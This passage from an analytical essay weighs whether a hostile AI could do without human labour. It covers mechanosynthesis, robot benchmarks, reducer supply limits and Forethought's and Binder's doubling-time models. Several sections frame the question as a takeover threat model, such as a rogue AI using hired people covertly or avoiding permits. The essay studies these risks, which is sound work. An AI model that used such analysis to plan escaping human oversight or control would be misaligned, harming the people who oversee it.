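Smalley had said that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and on bare silicon he was nearly right. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the conditions, as Drexler had said a designer could, and they needed neither water nor an enzyme. The shortness of Smalley's list remains a serious objection, since these papers add only a few reactions to it.

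The results also make part of titotal's account out of date, because people can now place carbon atoms mechanically, though on silicon rather than diamond. The largest carbon pattern in Cowie and colleagues' paper has 18 atoms. The chance of an error rises as structures grow. At the rates in the table, the four operations that build two neighbouring chains would all succeed about 70% of the time. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, all 100 steps of a longer build would succeed about one time in 20. A builder can correct some mistakes, and Blue and colleagues removed stray silicon atoms. Their 163 successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate of almost 2%, since a tool that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of such a run.

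Speed is an even bigger problem. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI system spent more than 25 hours arranging 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper, according to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*. It made about 900 moves, learning from each how best to push, but a person sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. The system slid whole molecules across a surface, so the title of AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) overstates what it did. The experiment shows that AI can take over skilled work at the microscope, but it is weak evidence that machines could build themselves.

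Each of those moves took about a minute. A typical bacterium contains very roughly 100 billion atoms, so a single tip that placed one atom a minute would need about 190,000 years to build something that size. At Drexler's million steps a second, it would take a little over a day. Anyone who expects nanotechnology to replace factories is relying on the faster rate, and no experiment has come close to it.

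Some companies that sound as if they are doing this work are building at a larger scale. One of titotal's readers suggested in 2023 that Atomic Machines, a Californian start-up, might be pursuing mechanosynthesis. When the company emerged from secrecy in October 2026, it described machines with features a few thousandths of a millimetre (thousands of atoms) across, according to The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay*. The company's first product is a power switch for data centres.

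### Doubling in days or weeks

Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* places nanotechnology last, after human workers directed by AI and then robot factories. It argues that self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because small things tend to copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their populations in days under ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks.

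The other part of the argument uses experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry makes more of something. Forethought estimates that the cost of a robot halves with every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and assumes that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. It starts with about 100,000 humanoid robots, a number that doubles in a year, and calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots, which is about 30 doublings away. If the cost halves every three doublings, it halves ten times, and the doubling time falls about a thousandfold, to roughly nine hours. If it halves every five doublings, the doubling time falls to about six days.

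If the cost halves with every doubling of production, the same calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second. That result isn't credible. The method includes no physical limit, so it can be used to derive any speed if production grows enough. A robot can also get cheaper without getting quicker to make. Forethought itself warns that other equipment, such as factories or mines, could limit overall growth if it improved more slowly.

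The remaining evidence that such speeds are possible comes from biology. Fruit flies breed that fast, but on rich food in which other organisms have already made most of the complicated molecules. Duckweed is a better example, since it can double in about two days using little more than sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It shows that physics allows a solar-powered machine to copy itself quickly from common materials, but not that such a machine could make anything other than copies of itself.

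A machine that replaced factories would have to make things other than copies of itself, including metals and silicon that cells can't produce. If it spent half its capacity on those products, its population would take twice as long to double. It would also need extra parts to make them, and would have to copy those parts whenever it copied itself. Nobody knows how much copying the extra parts would slow it down.

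Defenders can fairly reply that evolution didn't select for industrial machines, so a good designer might do much better. Jets, for example, fly faster than any bird. But engineers achieved that partly because factories build jets, so a jet doesn't have to reproduce, as a self-copying machine would.

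## What robots can do and how many can be made

An AI that couldn't build molecular machines would need ordinary robots to avoid depending on people. Robots are less clumsy than they were two years ago, but critics who say an AI would start with few actuators can argue that robots are still clumsy and that there aren't many of them. Whether there are many depends on which kinds you count.

### Moravec's paradox

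When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person had to move its pieces. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already written in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

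The usual explanation, which Moravec himself gave, is evolution. Animals had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, so people rarely think of it as a skill.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that a skill's age can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also old and computers do it far faster than people. He adds that getting better at the skill must also have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. He estimates that a human brain does about as much computing per second as one H100 chip, and learns from much less data than the best AI models. If he is right, the brain handles objects well because it has better ways of learning, and a robot wouldn't need an enormous computer to match it. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's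 Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes instead that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work. His calculation that machines take over physical work about 80 years after mental work depends almost entirely on that assumption.

An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox. The essay also warns against taking comfort from the difficulty of robotics. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something computers couldn't do until they suddenly improved at it in about 2012.

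### The parts of a physical task

To fetch a mug from a cupboard, a robot has to find the mug and work out that it must open the door first. Then it has to get its fingers round the mug's handle and grip hard enough to lift the mug but not so hard that it breaks. If the mug slips, the robot has to notice and try again. Roboticists call these abilities perception, planning, grasping, force control and recovery from error.

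Language models have helped robots most with perception and planning, since the leading models now take in images as well as text. Until recently, they mainly drew up the plan. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) explains that engineers wrote the geometric calculations that determined exactly where the gripper should go. In 2026, several teams used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to choose the movements as well.

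*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 240 questions based on images of robots at work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at recognising success or failure than at choosing the next action. It judged correctly whether the robot was making progress 76% of the time and whether the robot had finished a step 83% of the time, but chose the right type of next action 60% of the time. No other model scored above 38% on the next action.

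It also took almost nine seconds to answer. A mug dropped from waist height hits the floor in less than half a second, so something faster has to control the grip. Some companies therefore combine a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the joints. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes one such system, Helix, from the robot maker Figure, in which the fast part runs 200 times a second. Grasping and force control depend mostly on the fast part, which general-purpose models have improved the least.

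### Language models in charge of robots

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, avoided the problem of hands by using a small wheeled robot without any. They asked six language models to drive it and deliver butter, with five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the layout in advance. The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. In one task, the person waiting for the robot had moved away from the place marked on its map. The people at the controls always noticed and asked where to go, but no model did.

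The robot also fell down some stairs. The model was trying to warn people about them and drove over the edge while moving closer to take a photograph. Problems with grasping or force control can't explain any of these failures, since the robot had nothing to grasp with. But the samples were small and the models date from 2025.

Claude got much better at programming a robot dog between two tests by Anthropic. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to the dog. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and six for the team without it.

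Those tasks were mostly software work, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball but couldn't correct its aim well enough, as the ball rolled, to push it to its destination. People with a handheld controller could do that after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it, so the dog itself was capable of the task.

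Homes are harder than an open floor. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LIVIN*, made digital copies of 30 real homes, including the clutter, and put a simulated humanoid robot in them. When GPT-6 Astra steered, the robot reached its destination on 41% of routes, compared with 7% and 4% for two systems designed for navigation. It also bumped into things about 55 times per route. In 35 tasks that involved handling things, the model succeeded in:

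- 62% of attempts to operate things with moving parts, such as cabinets
- 33% of attempts to push or pull objects
- 24% of attempts to pick something up and put it somewhere
- 12.5% of attempts at longer tasks that combined several steps

A simulation can get friction and contact wrong, so a real robot might do better or worse. The study includes no score for a person steering the same humanoid, so part of the difficulty may lie in the robot or its controls. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study of Claude models in which performance depended strongly on how the researchers connected the model to the robot, so a poor score can result from a poor connection.

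The tests on real machines are simpler. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes 31 runs in which Claude Fable 5 guided a robot around a laboratory and an office. The researchers chose the runs by hand, so they did not treat the success rate as a measure of performance. The robot had trouble with doorways because its camera went through before the rest of it. Li and colleagues used a general-purpose Qwen model to control a real robot arm, which put small objects into a bowl or a box in 95% of 120 attempts. In half of the 120 attempts, a person deliberately moved things while the arm was working.

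Li and colleagues also compared their system, MotorMind, with models that other teams had trained on robot data. They used simulated tabletop tasks, then changed the objects, positions, wording or goals.

| System | Success on original tasks | Success after changes | Time per original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained on these tasks | 98% | 63% | 6 seconds |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on these tasks | 98% | 51% | 6 seconds |
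| π0.5, not trained on these tasks | 0% | 0% | 8 seconds |
| MotorMind, not trained on these tasks | 67% | 54% | 223 seconds |

The trained models are fast and reliable at what they have practised, but when the goal itself changed, π0.5 succeeded only 23% of the time and MotorMind 58%. Replacing the Qwen model with the stronger GPT-6 Sol raised MotorMind's score on the original tasks to 83%, without any new robot data. An AI developer could therefore make robots more capable without doing any robotics. However, MotorMind takes four minutes to move a bowl, which is too slow to replace many factory workers.

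### New rooms and paid work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control in 14 tasks, from folding laundry to inspecting pipes underwater. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. The greater problem was getting a robot to repeat its success with new objects or in a new place.

The best results in unfamiliar homes come from Physical Intelligence, which trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, π0.5 tidied bedrooms almost as well as a version trained in those same homes, though it often needed more than one try. A later model folded 50 items it hadn't seen before in a new home. On a set of harder tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, the company's robots succeeded only about half the time, even with extra training. The company ran these tests itself, and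 independent tests in strangers' homes are rare.

Robots' performance at factory work varies just as much. Battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug in cables with 99% reliability. But Rivière and Denain found no robot that could assemble IKEA furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot held the planks while a person put in all the screws.

Robots in commercial use mostly do simple jobs in places arranged to suit them. Dyna Robotics says its machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, roughly 2,200 a day, and that 99% were good enough. It also reports that one robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a human would take about a minute per napkin, a slow pace unless the fold was elaborate.

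Amazon's Vulcan, a stationary robot arm, picks up and stores goods at close to human speed. Amazon engineers reported in 2025 that it had stored more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed over 99% of the time. Even so, an arm that handled 200 items an hour and failed once in 100 would need help every half hour. Vulcan calls a person when it gets stuck, but an AI that had got rid of people would have to send another robot.

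### Touch and training data

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well by watching videos. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video records none of what they detect. He describes an experiment in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up and light a match. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could see as well as before. Engineers had recorded sound and images for decades before training AI on the recordings, but Brooks says they have no comparable tradition of recording touch.

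Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of training data. He calculated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less experience to learn from. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, so that they can collect data while they work. Both men have commercial interests in robots that follow this approach. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and Goldberg co-founded one that makes parcel sorters.

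People who expect scale to solve the problem can cite *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. The model completed 57% of a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, almost 11 percentage points more than the previous best. The largest improvement came on combinations of tasks that weren't in its training data, where a model that had only memorised that data would do worst.

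Goldberg's 100,000 years is almost 9,000 times as much as 100,000 hours, but 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record the missing amount in about 14 months. Few companies will buy that many robots until the robots are useful, though an AI with a government's backing could have the state pay for them.

The comparison is rough, because an hour of reading and an hour of moving objects may not teach the same amount. Quantity also doesn't seem to be the only problem. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours, half the length of Xiaomi's recordings, and can clear the table in a stranger's house. Children may learn more from each hour, as Erdil's argument implies, or they may learn from touch, as Brooks would say.

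Touch can't be essential for everything, though. For more than 20 years, surgeons stitched tissue by sight, using robotic instruments that gave them no feeling of force. This shows that the hardware can do delicate work without touch when a human interprets what is seen, but it doesn't show that current software can take the human's place. The evidence supports Brooks and Goldberg about the present, since picking things up is still among the weakest skills in Xu and colleagues' tests. It gives much less support to the view that the weakness will last for decades, because both the robot-trained and the general-purpose models are improving quickly.

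### How many robots the world makes

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It looks at current growth and at past emergencies that forced factories to make more, then estimates how long it takes to build a robot factory and which parts would run out.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
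|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Factory arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time for robots is about three years, but it varies enormously between types. Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, partly because there are so few of them. Denain and Rivière think most customers want humanoids for research or publicity, so today's growth is weak evidence about demand for robots that do useful work.

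In the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to almost tripling each year. Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable emergencies that a rush of demand might multiply the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That would cut the doubling time to between five and eight months for four-legged robots, and to between 10 and 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

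In China, a company with unlimited money could probably build a new factory in six to nine months, while in most Western countries it takes at least two years. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months, so the conversions in *AI 2027* are plausible. Parts for the robots are harder to find.

### Reducers

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. A robot's knee needs more torque and less speed. A reducer is a compact set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque. If the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed, it gets 100 times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

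The gears have to fit very closely, because the error from any looseness grows along the limb. If a shoulder joint can wobble by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by more than a millimetre, which is enough to miss a small socket.

Denain and Rivière's example humanoid needs six planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, for joints that carry heavy loads. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, in which a disc rolls inside a ring of pins, for joints such as elbows. The world makes about three million precise planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year. Either total is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output in 2025.

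Even that figure assumes that all the reducers go to humanoids. Factory arms need them too, so an AI that took the whole supply would stop the production of many arms. Making more reducers would raise the limit only to about 1.25 million humanoids a year, when the world's supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out, though Denain and Rivière say they may have underestimated that supply.

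Manufacturers can raise these limits. Reducers must be accurate to within thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does, and Chinese companies are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a rush of demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. Robots with nimble fingers would use up some of the gain, since they could need at least three times as many reducers. Simple grippers need far fewer, and Physical Intelligence has done some precise work with them.

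If the rush began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, in mid-2028. If most of those robots are humanoids, the scenario is more than two years ahead of an already optimistic estimate. In the scenario's defense, Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that help build robots.

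### Machines that aren't humanoid

Humanoids are a tiny share of the machines that an AI could direct, though they get most of the attention. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most repeat a fixed program and fail when a part is out of place, which a well-run factory prevents. Rivière and Denain say that a humanoid is rarely the best machine for industrial work.

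Machines that only have to travel are further ahead than machines that handle things. A delivery robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but a robot hand that far off will miss the glass it is reaching for. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and mining companies run thousands of driverless trucks.

Drones are also easier to make. The war in Ukraine pushed production of small piloted attack drones above two million a year, and that production started in workshops rather than purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. The drones would still need charging, since even flying drones built for endurance typically last about two hours.

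Most of the 33 million wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which would be of little use to a hostile AI. But the machines most useful for watching people, carrying goods or attacking are already mass-produced. The AI would need something closer to a human body for irregular jobs in buildings designed for people, such as clearing a jammed conveyor or replacing a worn bearing. Those jobs depend on picking things up, which GPT-6 Astra's simulated humanoid failed to do properly about three times out of four.

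## How fast an automated industry could grow

Factories run by people might make several million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but that estimate leaves out robots that help build robots. A robot factory needs steel, motors, machine tools and electricity. If robots could dig the ore, build the power stations and staff the factory, each batch of robots would help make a larger batch.

Forethought calls this an industrial explosion, meaning physical growth that accelerates once machines build the machines that build more machines. The factories together must be able to make everything they contain, but no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that the idea gets about 1% as much attention as AI improving its own software.

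Amdahl's law limits how much a single project can gain from faster thinking. For a whole economy, the limit is how quickly the stock of machines can grow.

### Why the doubling time matters so much

If a stock of N₀ robots doubles every D years, then after t years the number is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

Suppose there are 20,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than the world made in 2025, and someone wants a billion. Reaching that number would take a 50,000-fold increase, or 15.6 doublings.

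| Doubling time | Time to reach one billion robots |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 47 years |
| 1 year | 16 years |
| 3 months | 4 years |

Starting with more robots helps less than one might expect, since growing from a million to a billion would still take about ten doublings. Production of robots of all kinds now doubles about every three years, so most of the disagreement is about whether full automation would cut the doubling time to one year or to a few months.

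### AI directing human workers

Forethought expects growth in physical output to begin before robots are good at physical work. In the first stage described in *The industrial explosion*, people still do this work, with instructions from AI. Workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI watches and corrects them as they work. It also plans the work of whole factories and coordinates people on large projects.

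Forethought's essay estimates three gains in output. The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might roughly double what a typical worker produces. The best companies are about three times as productive as the average, so better organisation might triple output. People whose office jobs AI has taken could move into manual work, which might double output again. Multiplying 2, 3 and 2 gives 12, which the essay rounds to about 10.

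The threefold gain from better organisation looks too high. Damon Binder, the physicist who designed the minimal solar power system, gives figures that suggest a smaller gain in the third part of his 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In a typical industry, a factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad factories comes from factors AI might improve, such as management and research. The rest comes from location, pricing and measurement errors. A third of 50% is about 17%, far below the 200% gain needed to triple output. Output per worker varies more, but often because some workers have better machines, which advice can't provide.

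A bricklayer who works twice as fast also needs twice as many bricks. To get ten times the output, an AI would have to expand brickworks, mines and power stations together, unless it could greatly reduce waste. This stage could still matter to a hostile AI because it requires no new robots, but the AI would depend on human workers throughout.

### Robot factories that copy themselves

In Forethought's second stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought expects this to go more slowly than progress in software. A company that has trained an AI can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid robot design would need years to build millions of them. Robot technology also improves more slowly. Forethought guesses that it doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

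Forethought's essay estimates the doubling time in two ways. One compares the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value (the essay prints billions, evidently by mistake). If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Forethought thinks that very capable AI managers could make this two to four times faster.

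The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. A humanoid that matched the best human workers and worked day and night might do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price would include only a small share of the factory's cost, because owners normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the first year's robots would have to cover the factory's whole cost. After allowing for this and for the extra cost of building in a hurry, Forethought gets one to two years. It then shortens that estimate because AI would replace the people who design and manage production.

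The main text concludes that doubling would take about a year, but the appendix's final estimate is "a few years". The essay is presented as a rough research note, and either estimate fits its evidence.

### Input-output tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates in more detail how fast an economy could grow if AGI ran all of it. He defines AGI as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He uses input-output tables, which governments compile by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. A row might show how much steel goes to carmakers, builders and toolmakers. Other tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he predicted America's 1950 steel needs to within a few percent.

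An imaginary economy with one industry shows how the calculation works. Let a be the materials it uses up for each dollar of output, w the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k the equipment it needs to produce a dollar of output a year. If the industry reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − w) / k

and doubles in about 0.69/g years. Suppose that it uses 50 cents of materials, loses 10 cents to wear and needs 70 cents of equipment. Then g is 0.57 a year, and the industry doubles in 1.2 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends mainly on how much equipment each dollar of output needs.

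Binder does the same for about 400 American industries at once, using the 2017 tables. The industries have to grow together, because a steelworks can't run without ore and electricity. John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for several sets of assumptions. The table below converts those rates into doubling times in years, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

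| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, as in an emergency | No machine ever stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

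The present economy grows much more slowly than an automated one could, mainly because it runs out of workers. A country that doubled its number of factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so owners have little reason to build them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. Once factories can make robots to do the work, owners will have a reason to invest far more.

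The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, warns against high confidence in forecasts of explosive growth because they apply models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. It defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double output in about 2.6 years. Binder's slowest case, at the bottom left of the table, falls just short of that threshold at 26% a year.

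### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder's best-known example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot has to work 1,000 hours to cover its cost, which takes just under six weeks since it works around the clock.

The assumptions are more doubtful. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that took five times as long as a person would need 30 weeks, even if it never stopped to charge or waited for a repair. The calculation also values the robot's work at a human wage, which would fall once robots became common. But Binder thinks robots can manage with simple hands. Amputees have long farmed and welded with hooks that had two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, though they had human brains to guide the hooks.

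Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the economy would take longer than that to double, because the robot can't work without tools and a factory. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot-making is only 1.4% of output, while construction is almost 20% and machinery 17%. He therefore says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but his own tables don't quite support this. With factories running as they do now, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing. Growth would still be fast, but about 40% slower.

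### Starting from the economy we have

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, metalworks and machine shops. Our economy has a larger share of services, such as restaurants and hospitals. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly America could shift to that kind of industrial economy if AI could do every job and people kept consuming as much as they do today.

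Machinery and metal production double within months, because they are now small and other industries can supply them with more inputs. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utilities as the best guide to the size of the whole economy. They take 4.3 years to double if factories keep their present hours, or 2.4 years if factories run day and night. Adding realistic construction delays to the faster case lengthens that to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly half as long.

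In Binder's model, there are about 20 million robots around the fourth year and, with factories running day and night, hundreds of millions by the eighth. Tearing down shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most.

An AI that controlled less of the economy would take longer to expand industry, but not proportionally longer. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into self-copying industry each year, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. For America, 0.1% is around $30 billion a year, less than the largest technology companies each spend on data centres. But to double total output, the project would have to grow as large as the rest of the economy, which would be hard to hide.

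Binder finds no way to double energy output with present methods within two years of full automation, however clever the AI is, so the critics are right about the early years. But they are wrong if they expect physical work to continue at roughly its present pace for decades.

### Energy payback and the solar design

Everything in an economy takes energy to make, including the equipment that supplies energy. The energy payback time is how long that equipment takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the growth rate couldn't exceed 1/T, where T is the payback time. The doubling time therefore can't be shorter than about 0.69T, or about a week in this example.

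Binder calculates a payback time of almost 1.6 years for an American power industry built from present-day solar farms. Power could then double no faster than about every 13 months, however quickly robots worked. That alone would limit a solar-powered version of the present economy to roughly one doubling a year.

Binder's minimal solar system avoids this by using far less material. Manufacturers build today's panels to survive outdoors for 25 years, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel only has to last long enough to replace itself several times. He designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. At night, power comes from batteries that turn iron into rust and back.

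With a thousand kilometres of power lines, this system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Binder estimates that the system could double in about 16 days, counting the energy that goes into the factories and the time it takes to build them.

Nobody has built it, and manufacturers don't yet make this kind of solar cell on a large scale. A catalyst in the battery would have to last a year but has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. More importantly, the estimate covers only energy, not the economy that uses it. In a version of Binder's model with other improvements, making energy completely free shortens the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does, but he has no comparable estimate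 for them.

Binder finds ways to speed up the rest of industry without new inventions. Factories without people don't need offices, lunches or drivers' cabs. Owners could buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy will be twice as big next year. They could also return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne, which makes sense again if the workers are cheap robots. Binder thinks such changes together would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. One reader of the third part suggests building everything at a fifth of the normal size, because small machines work faster, and estimates a doubling time of five weeks. That estimate relies on rough scaling rules, which the reader admits don't hold for ovens and electric motors.

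### Hauling, building and mining

Kaveh objects that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. He is attacking the assumption that output quickly becomes new equipment. A simple formula from the third part of Binder's series helps to test this. If an industry would grow at rate k without delays, and everything it makes takes a time τ to arrive, its actual growth rate g satisfies

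g = k × e^(−gτ)

Transport time is a weak objection to the idea that an automated industry could double every year, but a much stronger one to the idea that it could double in weeks. If every part spent three weeks at sea, the time Hotz gives for goods from China, an industry that would otherwise double in 52 weeks would take 54, and one that would otherwise double in two weeks would take more than three and a half weeks.

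Factories can make more ships and lorries if, as Kaveh might reply, there aren't enough, and Binder's tables include freight as an industry. Binder's solar design is more vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that within 38 days a lorry can carry goods that took as much energy to make as the lorry did. In American trucking today, this takes about two years.

Building new factories causes longer delays. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Because builders add materials gradually, the materials wait on average about half the construction time before the factory is finished. Going by Binder's table, if every structure took four years to build, the doubling time with factories running day and night would rise from about 11 months to 17. Growth would be considerably slower, but still much faster than ordinary industrial growth.

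An average can hide one industry that can't keep up. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thinks chips could be that industry, perhaps only after several doublings, because they are so complex and their factories take so long to build. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that investors could make up for long lead times by starting more factories, though he says he hasn't looked at this in detail. The reader has a good case, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and using tables in dollars means assuming that twice the spending buys twice the output. But another reader points out that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers, and that many robots could use them.

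Mining is only about 1% of output, and growth would hardly change even if copper took three times as much equipment to extract. Oil is a bigger constraint. An economy that grew fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. Switching to current solar or nuclear technology would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

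These figures cover the equipment a mine needs but not the time it takes to open one. S&P Global, which tracks the industry, found in 2023 that mines had taken almost 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Exploration and studies took most of that time, and construction took only a few years. An AI could probably plan a mine much faster, but it would still have to drill to find out what was underground.

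### Permits

Part of the delay in opening a mine or a factory is waiting for permission. *A Cascade of Conscientiousness*, which announces a robotics project at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls America's rules the main obstacle to building and spreading robotics technology. It mentions environmental permits and land-use law, but says the problem often lies in rules on other subjects. The foundation wants to loosen these rules, so it has a reason to emphasise them.

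Binder's estimate of four to eight months leaves out regulatory delays. He agrees that rules would slow an industrial explosion, but doubts that they could stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring one, and if America banned them, China might not. This is plausible for ordinary companies, but permits would be a bigger obstacle for a rogue AI working secretly through hired people, since applying for one means telling the authorities what it plans to build. An AI that a government had put in charge of industry might not need permits.

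### Tasks that only people can do

Economists call a task a bottleneck if a shortage of it holds back output, however much there is of everything else. Bara adds physical bottlenecks to a model of AGI by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his example, output is the square root of mental work times physical work. If AI increases mental work a hundredfold while physical work stays the same, output rises only tenfold. Output can keep growing this way, but each doubling takes four times as much mental work.

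Bara's estimate that machines would take 92 years to automate physical work is much less useful. It assumes that the world's computing power grows by 22% a year, far more slowly than AI companies have been adding it recently. He also treats an estimate of what the world's AI chips can do in one second as the amount they do in a year. Correcting this mistake reduces the estimate from 92 years to about six.

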